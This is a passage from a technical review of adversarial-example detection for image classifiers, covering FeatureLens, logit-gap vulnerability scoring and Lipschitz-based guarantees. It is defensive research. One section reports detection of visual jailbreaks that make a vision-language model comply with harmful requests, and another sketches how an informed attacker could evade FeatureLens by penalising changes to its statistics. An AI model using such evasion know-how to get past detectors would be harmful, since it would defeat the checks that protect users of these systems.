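A detector can also examine only the pixels, without using the classifier it protects. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an image with 51 numbers and passes them to a small classifier that decides whether the image is adversarial.

Nine of the numbers come from a two-dimensional Fourier transform, which splits the image into coarse and fine patterns. They include the share of energy in the low, middle and high frequencies and the entropy of the spectrum. Another 39 describe the brightness gradients, which show how sharply and in which direction neighbouring pixels differ. These are the mean, standard deviation and entropy of the gradients, and a 36-bin histogram of their directions. One number gives the density of edges, and another gives the average response to a set of texture filters. The last is the maximum mean discrepancy, which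 measures how far the image lies from a reference set of normal images.

A small perturbation can change such statistics because it is often less smooth than a photograph. Suppose four neighbouring pixels of clear sky all have a brightness of 200. An attack that shifts them by 8 in alternating directions makes them 208, 192, 208 and 192, so the difference between neighbours rises from 0 to 16. The same change is much harder to notice in a patch of grass, where neighbours already differ by 50. Yang and colleagues found that the share of middle-frequency energy and the entropy of the spectrum were among the statistics that most influenced the decision. Dropping 14 of the less useful ones reduced performance by about 5%.

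The FeatureLens paper also includes a proof that clean and attacked images are linearly separable, but the proof covers only one pair of images at a time, and a plane can separate any two different points. A detector needs one boundary that separates all attacked images from all clean ones. The theorem doesn't imply that such a boundary exists, so the evidence for FeatureLens is experimental.

### Known attacks, unseen attacks and jailbreaks

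Yang and colleagues tried three classifiers on the 51 numbers: a support vector machine (SVM), a neural network with two small hidden layers, and XGBoost with 100 trees. They tested them on FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and DAmageNet, a ready-made set of adversarial ImageNet images. With 3,000 clean and 3,000 attacked images for each attack, accuracy on a known attack was between 97.8% and 99.9%. A detector with 99.75% accuracy has an FPR of 0.25% if its errors are split evenly between clean and attacked images. That is low for this literature, but if one input in 10,000 were an attack, only about 4% of the inputs it flagged would be attacks.

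Accuracy on unseen attacks varied more. The table shows it for detectors trained on PGD and on Carlini–Wagner (C&W), with the AUROC in brackets.

| Trained on | Tested on | SVM | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | C&W | 98.0% (0.987) | 95.8% (0.994) | 91.6% (0.998) |
| PGD | DAmageNet | 97.0% (0.984) | 90.4% (0.996) | 91.9% (0.997) |
| C&W | PGD | 98.4% (0.987) | 99.3% (0.999) | 99.4% (0.999) |
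| C&W | DAmageNet | 88.8% (0.980) | 86.2% (0.992) | 89.8% (0.993) |

The AUROC hardly falls on unseen attacks, even where the accuracy drops below 90%. The detector still ranks attacked images above clean ones almost every time, but the threshold it learned from one attack is wrong for another. Setting the threshold for a fixed FPR, using only clean images, might prevent part of this drop in accuracy.

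Yang and colleagues call XGBoost the best overall. It has the highest AUROC, but the SVM has a higher average accuracy (96.9% against 95.2%). These averages include a mixed test set that contains the attack used in training, so they do not measure performance on unseen attacks alone. Yang and colleagues' version of Attack as Detection (A²D), which estimates how hard an image is to attack, reached an average accuracy of 83% to 84%.

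FeatureLens was also tested on *visual jailbreaks*, images altered so that a vision-language model complies with a harmful request. These attacks don't aim to change a label, so a detector has no fixed pair of classes whose logit gap it could measure. FeatureLens detected 86.8% correctly at a budget of 16/255, 94.8% at 64/255 and 98.2% without a limit. The smallest of these budgets is twice the usual 8/255, and fainter perturbations would probably be harder to detect.

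The paper's main text reports no attack by someone who knows about FeatureLens, so the reported accuracies apply only to attackers who ignore the detector. An attacker who knew about it could compute the original image's 51 numbers and add a penalty to PGD for any departure from them. Most of the statistics are smooth functions of the pixels, and smooth approximations exist for the histogram and the edge count. An ImageNet picture usually enters the network as about 150,000 pixel values, so an attacker can keep 51 numbers nearly constant and still have many ways to change the image.

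The main text also includes no test on non-adversarial images that are noisy, blurred or heavily compressed. Noise raises high-frequency energy and compression lowers it, so both seem likely to cause false alarms here, as compression did for the median filter.

### Access, data and cost

If an attacker alters an image of a truck so that its logits exactly match those of a genuine cat image, no score computed from those logits can distinguish the two. The recovery test still can if the middle layers respond to the altered image as a truck, and FeatureLens can if the perturbation is visible in the pixel statistics.

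| | Logit gap | RLT | FeatureLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the score | Final logits | Features from many layers and the softmax output | Pixels |
| Access to the classifier | Its logits | Its inner layers | None |
| Data for fitting | Clean images, to set a threshold | Clean images without labels | Clean and attacked images |
| Extra work per input | Finding the two largest logits | At least one more pass through the network, plus the recovery networks | 51 statistics and a small classifier |
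| Result against an informed attacker | Easy to evade | Most attacks succeed at 8/255 and 5% FPR | No test in the main text |

One check of RLT's calibration used 40,000 clean images to fit the recovery networks and transformations, 5,000 to compute the percentiles and up to 5,000 to set the threshold. Setting the threshold requires far fewer, since with 100 images the FPR still averaged close to 5%, though it varied by about 2 percentage points from sample to sample. FeatureLens needs fewer images in total, but half of them must be adversarial, and the choice of attack affects how well the threshold transfers.

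Finding the gap in a ten-class output takes fewer than 20 comparisons and one subtraction. RLT takes about 0.49 billion arithmetic operations per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 0.72 billion for BEYOND. It also adds 2.59 million parameters to ResNet-110's 1.73 million. Much smaller recovery networks can work almost as well. On CIFAR-100, a version with about 74,000 parameters had an AUROC of 0.996 for PGD, compared with 0.998 for the largest version. On MobileNet, however, a similar reduction in size lowered the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.877.

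Yang and colleagues report that their classifiers have between 1,000 and 30,000 parameters, but they give no time per image in the main text. Most of the computation goes into the statistics. A Fourier transform of a 224 × 224 image takes roughly four million operations, and the texture filters probably take more, but the total should still be well below the billions of operations in one pass through a typical ImageNet network.

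Because FeatureLens works independently of the classifier, it can run first, or protect a commercial service that returns only a label. It also gives an image the same score whichever classifier follows. It can detect altered pixels, but not whether the alteration changed the label, so it may also reject images that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

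## The logit gap as a measure of vulnerability in adversarially trained models

Most of the detectors discussed so far look for altered inputs. Ngnawé and colleagues instead use the logit gap to find unaltered images that an attacker could alter slightly to change the predicted class. This works well on most adversarially trained networks.

Such a warning identifies predictions worth checking with a slower method, like a full attack or a formal proof that no change within the budget flips the label. Running either on every image would take too long, and exact proof methods only work on networks with up to about 100,000 activations.

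### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training lowers the loss on the training images as they are. Adversarial training lowers it on the worst altered version of each image that fits the budget $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\delta$ for the alteration and $y$ for the correct class. Nobody can compute the exact maximum for a deep network, so PGD approximates it. At each step of training, PGD alters a batch of images to raise the loss, and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

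Adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from many images, but others remain too close to it. Ngnawé and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network. It classified 81.9% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but only 36.9% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255. For about 45% of the test images, therefore, the network's prediction was correct but an attack could change it. A vulnerability detector has to separate these images from the ones that the network classifies correctly even under attack.

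### Margin consistency

Let $d(x)$ be the input-space boundary distance of an image $x$, and $\text{gap}(x)$ its logit gap. A network is *margin-consistent* if the two put every pair of images in the same order:

$$d(x_1) \leq d(x_2) \iff \text{gap}(x_1) \leq \text{gap}(x_2).$$

Ngnawé and colleagues prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every budget, there is a threshold on the gap that flags all vulnerable images and no others. The threshold depends on the budget.

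The first half of the proof starts with any finite set of images and any budget $\varepsilon$. The threshold is the gap of the vulnerable image farthest from the boundary. No other vulnerable image is farther away, so by consistency none has a larger gap, and the detector flags every vulnerable image. Every robust image is farther away, so its gap is larger and it passes. If none of the images is vulnerable, a threshold of zero works.

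For the second half, suppose consistency fails: image A has a smaller gap than image B but lies farther from the boundary. If the budget equals B's distance, B is vulnerable and A is not. Any threshold high enough to flag B also flags A, so no threshold separates the vulnerable images from the rest at that budget.

For example, suppose three images have distances of 3/255, 6/255 and 12/255 and gaps of 0.5, 1.2 and 2.5. At a budget of 8/255, the first two are vulnerable, and a threshold of 1.2 separates them from the third. If the gaps of the second and third images were swapped, catching the second would require a threshold of 2.5, which would also flag the third. At a budget of 4/255, the swap would not affect detection, because only the first image is vulnerable. Good detection at one budget is therefore weaker evidence than consistency.

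The equivalence has a small exception when two images are equally far from the boundary but have different gaps. They violate the definition, but they are always vulnerable or robust together, and a threshold can still separate them from the rest. The exact requirement is that an image with a smaller gap never lies farther from the boundary. Exact ties are rare in measured distances, so the exception hardly matters in practice.

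### Measuring the distances

No real network is perfectly consistent, so Ngnawé and colleagues use Kendall's rank correlation $\tau$ to measure how close each one comes. It is the share of image pairs that the gap and the distance put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a $\tau$ of 0.75 means that the two orderings match on 87.5% of pairs, and a $\tau$ of 0 means that they match on half.

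They tested 19 networks on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. They took most of these from RobustBench, a public collection of robust networks, and trained five ResNet-18s themselves. To estimate the distances, they ran FAB (fast adaptive boundary), a minimal-distortion attack, on all 10,000 test images of each dataset. They set no limit on the size of the change, so the attack could reach the boundary from any image.

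FAB may miss the smallest change, so its distances are upper bounds, and some images that count as robust may be vulnerable. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) makes the same point about minimum-norm attacks in general, which only estimate how a network's accuracy declines as the budget grows. As a check, Ngnawé and colleagues compared the share of images that were correctly classified and had an estimated distance above 8/255 with the accuracy under AutoAttack. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100. The agreement is good, but the check compares only totals at a single budget.

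### Results at 8/255

The table shows a selection of the networks. Its last column gives the share of robust images that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of vulnerable images. All of these images are unaltered, so this false positive rate (FPR) means something different from the FPR of an attack detector.

| Dataset | Training method | Accuracy under attack | $\tau$ | AUROC | Robust images flagged |
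|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MMA | 41.4% | 0.28 | 0.675 | 82.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | DyART | 63.9% | 0.43 | 0.833 | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 39.1% | 0.68 | 0.930 | 29.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard adversarial training | 36.9% | 0.75 | 0.954 | 23.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | With images from a diffusion model | 67.3% | 0.74 | 0.968 | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaled to larger budgets | 52.5% | 0.81 | 0.977 | 13.4% |
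| CIFAR-100 | With pretraining | 28.4% | 0.74 | 0.944 | 30.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Stopped early | 19.0% | 0.83 | 0.966 | 18.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Helper-based | 28.9% | 0.85 | 0.980 | 12.4% |

All 30 networks except MMA and DyART had a $\tau$ between 0.68 and 0.85 and an AUROC between 0.930 and 0.980. Even so, catching 95% of the vulnerable images meant also flagging 12% to 33% of the robust ones.

These false alarms matter less than they would in attack detection, because vulnerable images are common. On the network with standard adversarial training, between 45% and 63% of the test images are vulnerable, depending on how many of the misclassified images are vulnerable. At a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 23.2%, about 77% to 87% of the flagged images would be vulnerable.

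A network doesn't have to be very robust for its gap to be informative. The early-stopped CIFAR-100 network withstands attacks on only 19% of images but has a $\tau$ of 0.83, while the DyART network withstands them on 64% and has a $\tau$ of 0.43. $\tau$ also doesn't fully determine detection at a single budget. The diffusion-model network and the pretrained one both have a $\tau$ of 0.74, but the pretrained one flags many more of the images that are robust. $\tau$ counts every pair of images, including pairs with almost the same distance, whereas AUROC at 8/255 counts only pairs on opposite sides of that budget.

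The results were similar in other settings. On ten CIFAR-10 networks trained for $\ell_2$ attacks, with a budget of 0.5, the AUROC was between 0.956 and 0.990. On five ImageNet networks it was between 0.910 and 0.963 at 4/255, but that test used only 1,000 images. On CIFAR, detection also stayed good at budgets other than 8/255, but below 2/255 or above 16/255 nearly all images fall into the same group, so the comparison is not very informative.

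Ngnawé and colleagues also tried the exact feature-space distance. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with the TRADES method, it reduced the share of robust images flagged from 30.9% to 25.7%. On CIFAR-100 it made almost no difference. They prefer the gap because, they say, it takes microseconds to compute, while finding the minimum distance can take a second. However, Liu and Qin's fDBD computes the distances to all boundaries with no measurable delay. The distances between class weights don't change after training, so a defender needs to compute them only once. The exact distance therefore seems worth using where it helps.

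The gap can also reduce the computation needed to test a whole network. Ngnawé and colleagues attack a random sample of images, find the gap threshold that best reproduces the measured robustness on that sample, and count how many of the remaining images are correctly classified with a gap above that threshold. With a sample of 300, the estimated accuracy under attack was usually within 2 percentage points of the true figure on CIFAR-10, but the estimates were inaccurate for the two networks with low correlations. *RDI* (2025) avoids attacks by comparing the distances between feature vectors within and between classes, and takes about one thirtieth of the time of a PGD test. However, it scores the network as a whole and doesn't identify which images are vulnerable.

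### Two networks that fail

The logit gap is nearly useless for detecting vulnerable images in the MMA network. Its AUROC is only 0.64, and a threshold that catches 95% of vulnerable images also flags 83% of robust ones. The DyART network has a much better AUROC, but its false positive rate at the same 95% detection rate is just as high.

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, argue that a single fixed budget doesn't suit every training image. If the budget is smaller than an image's distance to the boundary, adversarial training increases a lower bound on that distance. If the budget is larger, it increases an upper bound, which doesn't guarantee that the distance itself grows. MMA (max-margin adversarial) training therefore gives each image its own budget. It runs PGD, then searches along the direction of the resulting perturbation for the point where the correct class and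 another class have equal logits. Lowering the loss at that point pushes the boundary away from the image. The method stops doing this once the distance exceeds a chosen maximum.

*Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) tracks whether the decision boundary moves towards or away from each image during training. Among images within 8/255 of the boundary, it moved towards fewer under DyART than under standard adversarial training, because DyART gives priority to increasing small distances.

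Individual budgets might weaken the relationship between gap and distance. For example, if training pushes the boundary away from the closest images without raising their gaps in proportion, those images will look more vulnerable than they are. But individual budgets can't be the whole explanation, because an MMA network trained for $\ell_2$ attacks had a $\tau$ of 0.66 and an AUROC of 0.959. Unequal distances between class weights don't explain much either, since using the exact feature-space distance raised the AUROC of the failing MMA network only from 0.675 to 0.708.

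### A learned substitute for the gap

For these two networks, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small neural network that predicts the input-space distance using the last-layer features. It has five layers of 512 units and outputs a single number, which they call a pseudo-margin. They estimated the distance for 5,000 training images, held out 1,000 of them for validation, and trained the small network on the rest to minimise the squared error between the pseudo-margin and the estimated distance.

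| Network | Score | $\tau$ | AUROC | Robust images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | Logit gap | 0.28 | 0.675 | 82.6% |
| MMA | Pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 0.885 | 51.1% |
| DyART | Logit gap | 0.43 | 0.833 | 83.4% |
| DyART | Pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 0.937 | 33.0% |

With the pseudo-margin, the DyART network performs roughly as well as the weakest consistent networks. The MMA network also improves a lot, but it still flags half of the robust images. Since the pseudo-margin uses the same features as the last layer, those features must contain distance information that the logit gap lacks. Extracting this information requires attacking thousands of images in advance, but each new image then needs only a pass through a small extra network.

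The approach resembles earlier work on *attackability*, which *OTI* (2026) reviews. Raina and Gales (2023) measured the smallest change to each image that flips one network's prediction, then trained a detector on these measurements to predict which images would be easy to attack on other networks. *OTI* proposes a measure that needs no network. Such a measure can identify images that tend to be fragile, but because it gives an image the same score for every network, it can't show which of two networks has a boundary farther from that image.

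### Why the gap might follow the distance

A Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the logits can change, isn't enough to make a network margin-consistent. Suppose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and the gap can shrink by at most 100 per unit of change to the image. An image at a distance of 0.02 from the boundary can then have a gap of at most 2, and one at 0.05 a gap of at most 5. If their actual gaps are 1.5 and 0.5, the farther image looks more vulnerable even though both gaps are within the limits. The bound, which is the basis of the certificates in the next section, therefore guarantees that an image with a large gap is far from the boundary, but an image with a small gap can be far away too.

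Ranking images by distance using their logit gaps also requires a lower limit on the gap relative to distance. If every gap in the example were between 80 and 100 times the distance, any image more than $100/80 = 1.25$ times as far away as another would have the larger gap. Only images at similar distances could be ranked in the wrong order.

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that robust networks come close to meeting both limits because their feature extractor $h$ behaves locally like an *isometry*, a map that preserves distances. More precisely, they suppose that

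$$\|x - x'\| = \kappa\,\|h(x) - h(x')\|,$$

with the same scaling factor $\kappa$ for every image, at least for changes that lead straight towards the boundary. The closest boundary point to the image would then map to the closest boundary point to its features. The distance in feature space would be proportional to the distance in input space, and the gap would be proportional to both if the class weights are equally far apart. The restriction to changes that lead towards the boundary is necessary, because a network that turns 3,072 pixel values into a few hundred features has to ignore most other changes.

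To test the idea, they measured how far the features moved between each image and the boundary point FAB found. This movement correlated with both the input-space distance and the logit gap. These correlations are consistent with a local isometry, but weaker properties, such as the pair of limits above, would also produce them.

They also warn that training for too long could destroy consistency. If neural collapse were complete, all images of a class would have the same features and the same gap, so the gap could no longer be used to rank them. In practice, small differences remain, and these carry the information about distance. Tight clusters may therefore make it harder to tell which in-distribution images are vulnerable, even if they help boundary scores detect out-of-distribution images, as Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's results suggest.

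### Using small gaps in training

Some recent methods use the gap during training, but a larger gap doesn't necessarily mean a more distant boundary. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) penalises each training image by $\max(0, 1 - \text{gap})^2$, where the gap is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. A network could eliminate this penalty for two images with gaps of 0.2 and 0.7 by raising both gaps to 1 without moving the boundary, and the gap could then no longer be used to distinguish the images. A second penalty, for predictions that change when the image changes slightly, should discourage this.

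Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, bring margin consistency to microscope slides of lung cancer. A slide is far too large for one pass, so their network cuts it into patches, averages the patch features with learned weights, and computes one gap for the whole slide. Slides with small gaps count more in training, with a weight of

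$$1 + \gamma\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{m - \text{gap}}{s}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $m$ is a chosen gap, $s$ sets how sharply the weight changes around it, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the effect. With the gaps scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and with $\gamma = 1$, $m = 0.5$ and $s = 0.1$, a slide with a gap of 0.2 gets a weight of 1.95 and one with a gap of 0.8 gets 1.05.

They report Kendall correlations of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation, similar to those of Ngnawé and colleagues. But they describe these as the alignment between features and logits, not between the gap and a measured change to the image. The feature-space distance is computed from logit differences, so a high correlation with the gap is unsurprising and doesn't show that slides with small gaps are easier to attack. The accuracy of their largest transformer rose from 92.0% to 95.2%, but both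 figures vary by about 5 percentage points, and the dataset has only 143 slides.

### Whether the same threshold catches attacks

Ngnawé and colleagues remark that the attacked images from their distance measurements also had logit gaps well below the thresholds for detecting vulnerable images. In 26 of the 30 consistent networks, 99% of these attacked images had a gap of at most 0.17, while the thresholds ranged from 1.20 to 11.04. The gaps came closest to the threshold in a wide residual network, where 99% were below 1.32 and the threshold was 2.02. On these networks, the vulnerability detector would flag nearly all of the attacked images.

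We can infer very little about attacks in general from this result, because FAB stops at the boundary, where the logit gap is close to zero on any network. PGD, by contrast, keeps widening the gap after the label has changed. Ngnawé and colleagues leave it to future work to study inputs crafted to evade detection by the gap.

Geometry, however, gives a reason to expect some success. Suppose an attacker alters an image by at most $\varepsilon$ and flips its predicted label. The original image has a different label and lies within $\varepsilon$ of the altered one, so the altered image is also within $\varepsilon$ of a decision boundary. It is therefore vulnerable by definition, however far past the boundary the attack has pushed it. If the network were margin-consistent on attacked images as well as clean ones, the threshold for $\varepsilon$ would detect every such attack.

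The measured correlations don't establish this, because they come only from clean test images. An attacker searches for images that combine a short distance with a large gap, which are the exceptions to consistency. Even a network with a $\tau$ of 0.85 on clean images might have many such exceptions that an attack could find. A direct test would be to run PGD at 8/255 on these networks, maximizing the wrong class's lead, and count how many attacked images exceed the threshold.

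*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) provides some related evidence by comparing 71 robust networks with ordinarily trained versions of the same architectures. Under PGD, the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were on average more confident in their wrong predictions than in their correct ones, while the robust networks were not. The average calibration error, which measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, was 0.68 for the ordinary networks and 0.27 for the robust ones. PGD thus seems less able to cause confident errors in robust networks.

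However, they compare wrong predictions with correct ones, not attacked images with clean ones, and they measure confidence instead of the gap. They also caution that the advantage depends on the attack, since confidence revealed errors about as poorly on robust networks as on ordinary ones when the attacks were unlike those used in training.

Zhang and colleagues tested an attack detector that compares the gap with an estimate of how fast the network's outputs can change. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, it flagged 93.6% of clean images. When the network was adversarially trained, it flagged 32.2%, while still catching at least 99% of the attacks. Many of those flagged clean images may be vulnerable, since a gap threshold that catches every attack on a margin-consistent network also flags every clean image whose distance to the decision boundary is within the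 attack budget.

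## Guarantees computed from the logit gap

A gap threshold chosen on clean test images may fail on an image designed to pass it. A defender who knows how fast the logits can change as the input changes can calculate a threshold that no attack within the budget can pass. Zhang and colleagues derive such a threshold for attacks with a Euclidean ($\ell_2$) budget. They then look for a substitute on ordinary networks, where no useful limit on that rate is known.

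### The largest gap an attack can reach

Suppose that an attack turns a clean image $x$ into $x'$ and changes the predicted class from $i$ to $j$. On the clean image, $i$ leads $j$ by at least $\text{gap}(x)$. On the attacked image, $j$ leads $i$ by at least $\text{gap}(x')$. The attack must therefore shift the difference between these two logits by at least the sum of the gaps:

$$\text{gap}(x) + \text{gap}(x') \leq |\Delta_i| + |\Delta_j| \leq \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|,$$

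where $\Delta$ is the change in the logits. The second step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality from the first section. If the network has a Lipschitz constant $L$ in Euclidean distance, a change to the image of length at most $\varepsilon$ moves the logits by at most $L\varepsilon$, so

$$\text{gap}(x) + \text{gap}(x') \leq \sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon.$$

With $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the two gaps add up to at most 0.71. If the clean image has a gap of 0.3, its attacked version can have a gap of at most 0.41. If the clean gap is 0.8, no attack within the budget can succeed.

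A detector receives only the input image, which may already be perturbed, so it can't compute the clean gap. To be safe, it has to allow for a clean gap barely above zero and reject every input with a gap below 0.71. It then catches every successful attack within the budget, whatever method the attacker used. PGD still widens the gap after crossing the boundary, but it can't reach 0.71 within the budget.

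The rule in effect rejects every input whose label isn't provably constant within $\varepsilon$. If an attacked image's label were provably constant within $\varepsilon$, the original image, which lies within that distance, would have the same label, and the attack would have failed. Tramèr had already pointed out that a provably robust classifier can serve as a detector, and he traces the idea to 2018 work by Wong and Kolter.

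### What the guarantee costs

The inequality is useful only if $L$ is known and small, and it is hard to build an accurate network with such an $L$. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proves that the usual layers handle even simple logical rules poorly, such as "all $d$ inputs are on". On at least one dataset, no network made of ordinary layers with bounded weights can guarantee its labels against changes larger than $1/(2d)$ per input. For 100 inputs that limit is 0.005, although a classifier that measures distances to the training examples can reach 0.5. The paper's network, SortNet, avoids the problem by sorting the inputs to each unit and weighting them by rank.

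Zhang and colleagues tested the guarantee on a SortNet for CIFAR-10, taking $L = 1$. They compared it with a rule that rejects every input whose certified radius, the distance within which the label provably can't change, is below $\varepsilon$. Both rules caught every attack.

| Budget $\varepsilon$ | Gap limit $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$ | Clean images flagged by the gap limit | Clean images flagged by the certified radius |
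|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 10.5% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 31.5% | 59.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 58.5% | 86.0% |
| 1.0 | 1.41 | 95.0% | 100.0% |

These budgets are small. If an attacker spreads a change of length 0.5 evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, each pixel value moves by about 2.3 brightness steps out of 255. To guarantee detection of such faint attacks, the defender must reject more than half of the clean images.

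The two rules look like the same test. The standard formula, which Zhang and colleagues also state, gives a certified radius of $\text{gap}/(\sqrt{2}L)$, which is below $\varepsilon$ exactly when the gap is below $\sqrt{2}L\varepsilon$. The last two columns should therefore match, but the paper presents their difference as an advantage of its method without explaining why they differ.

The likely cause is a mismatch of norms. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues designed SortNet so that no logit can change by more than the largest change to any pixel, a limit in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The top two logits can then both move by the full amount in opposite directions, so the certified radius is gap/2, and a radius below $\varepsilon$ means a gap below $2\varepsilon$. If so, the gap limits for the last column are 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 2.0. Across all eight results, the share of flagged images then rises with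 the limit from 10.5% to 100%, except for a drop from 59.0% at 0.60 to 58.5% at 0.71. A higher limit can't flag fewer of the same images, but a half-point drop could easily come from using different samples.

If this is the explanation, the lower limit isn't a valid guarantee for SortNet. Consider a network with two logits, $p - 0.5$ and $0.5 - p$, where $p$ is the value of one pixel. It satisfies SortNet's condition, since neither logit changes by more than the pixel does. At $p = 0.55$ the network predicts the first class with a gap of 0.1. If an attacker lowers the pixel by 0.5, the network predicts the second class with a gap of 0.9. This is above the limit of 0.71, so the detector accepts the image.

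SortNet's design instead justifies a limit of $2\varepsilon$, because no pixel can change by more than the Euclidean length of the whole change. The last column of the table would then show what a real guarantee on this network sacrifices. The perfect detection in the experiments doesn't establish which limit is correct. An attack of length 0.5 spread evenly over the image changes each pixel value by only 0.009, which can shift the lead of one SortNet class over another by at most 0.018. Testing the limit would require attacks that put most of the change into a few pixels.

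### Replacing the constant with a search

For an ordinary network, the provable values of $L$ are so large that the limit exceeds almost every gap, so the detector would reject almost every input. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate a separate constant for each input. Their first detector, D_Adv, attacks the input $z$ to produce a second image $z'$. The attack takes up to ten gradient steps away from the predicted class, stays within $\varepsilon$ of $z$, and stops if the label changes.

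Let $g(z')$ be the lead that the class predicted for $z$ has at $z'$, which is negative if the label has changed. Since $z'$ never lies farther than $\varepsilon$ from $z$, the estimated constant is

$$L' = \frac{\text{gap}(z) - g(z')}{\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon}.$$

The detector then puts $L'$ into the inequality, uses $g(z')$ in place of the unknown clean gap, and rejects the input if

$$\text{gap}(z) + g(z') \leq \sqrt{2}\,L'\,\varepsilon.$$

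However, the right-hand side equals $\text{gap}(z) - g(z')$ by the definition of $L'$, so the Lipschitz constant cancels and the condition reduces to $g(z') \leq 0$. D_Adv therefore rejects an input exactly when its own short attack reaches a tie or changes the label. In the terms of the previous section, it tests for vulnerable inputs by running an attack instead of reading the logit gap.

The detector should catch attacks if ten steps are enough, since every successfully attacked image is itself vulnerable, as the previous section explained. It also raises false alarms because it rejects every clean image whose label it can change. On a VGG16 network for CIFAR-10, at budgets of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, it flagged 15%, 30%, 75% and 93% of clean images, while the strongest attack in the paper changed the labels of 11%, 26%, 81% and 99%.

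The second detector, D_lc, also climbs in the opposite direction. It takes ten gradient steps that increase the input's gap and ends at an image $\tilde z$, which the paper calls the local centroid. The idea is that an attacked image, being close to the boundary, should have a longer way to go to a nearby peak. If $z$ is an attacked version of $x$, the climb doesn't change its label, so $\tilde z$ and $x$ have different labels and the inequality applies to them too. They must be at least $(\text{gap}(\tilde z) + \text{gap}(x))/(\sqrt{2}L)$ apart. Since $x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $z$,

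$$\|\tilde z - z\| \geq \frac{\text{gap}(\tilde z) + \text{gap}(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L} - \varepsilon.$$

D_lc rejects the input if this condition holds with $g(z')$ in place of $\text{gap}(x)$ and with a constant $L'$ that it estimates from $\tilde z$ and $z'$. The constant doesn't cancel completely here, but if the search has changed the label, $g(z')$ is negative and the fraction is at most the larger of $\varepsilon$ and the distance from $\tilde z$ to $z'$. Neither can exceed $\|\tilde z - z\| + \varepsilon$, so the condition holds. D_lc therefore rejects everything that D_Adv rejects on the same search, plus some inputs for which the search came close to changing the label.

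### Results on ordinary networks

The table shows the share of successful BIM attacks that each detector caught, followed by the share of clean images it flagged. VGG16 classifies CIFAR-10 images, and the other two networks classify ImageNet images.

| Network | Budget | D_Adv | D_lc |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.1 | 100% / 29.5% | 100% / 29.9% |
| VGG16 | 0.5 | 100% / 92.7% | 100% / 93.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 99.5% / 9.0% | 99.7% / 9.4% |
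| ResNet-50 | 0.5 | 99.6% / 34.4% | 99.3% / 32.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.0 | 99.8% / 54.8% | 99.8% / 53.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.1 | 97.4% / 2.8% | 100% / 3.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.5 | 97.0% / 14.0% | 99.0% / 15.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.0 | 98.0% / 25.0% | 99.3% / 26.6% |

The two detectors give nearly the same results, as expected from the algebra. D_lc flags slightly fewer clean images than D_Adv in two of the ResNet-50 rows. This would be impossible if the searches were identical, so the runs presumably differed a little.

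The ImageNet rows' large advantage over the VGG16 rows is less impressive than it looks, because an ImageNet picture has about 49 times as many pixel values. A change of length 1.0 spread evenly over the picture moves each value by only about 0.7 brightness steps. Zhang and colleagues tried a version of D_lc for per-pixel budgets on the CIFAR-10 network. It caught 99.5% of PGD attacks at 1.5/255 while flagging 80% of clean images, and all PGD attacks at 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget, while flagging 90.5% of clean images.

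The paper also compares its detectors with ContraNet, which trains a generator to reconstruct an image from the class the network predicted, and flags the image if the reconstruction looks too different. On the VGG16 network, ContraNet caught between 75% and 88% of attacks and flagged 9% of clean images at every budget. At a budget of 0.05, D_Adv caught every attack but flagged 15.3% of clean images, which may well be the better trade-off. At 0.5, ContraNet caught 85% of attacks and still flagged only 9% of clean images, while D_Adv rejected nearly everything. The claim that the new detectors "match or outperform" the others therefore holds for the detection rate but not for the false alarm rate. However, ContraNet doesn't scale to ImageNet.

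A²D, the other main competitor, flags inputs that are unusually easy to attack. This assumes that attacked images lie closer to the boundary than clean ones, but Roth and colleagues found that their PGD images lay farther away. On the vision transformer, A²D caught 89.5% of attacks at a budget of 0.1 and 93.1% at 1.0, and flagged 11.2% of clean images at every budget. D_lc caught more attacks than A²D at budgets of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. It flagged fewer clean images than A²D at 0.1 and 0.3, but more than twice as many at 1.0.

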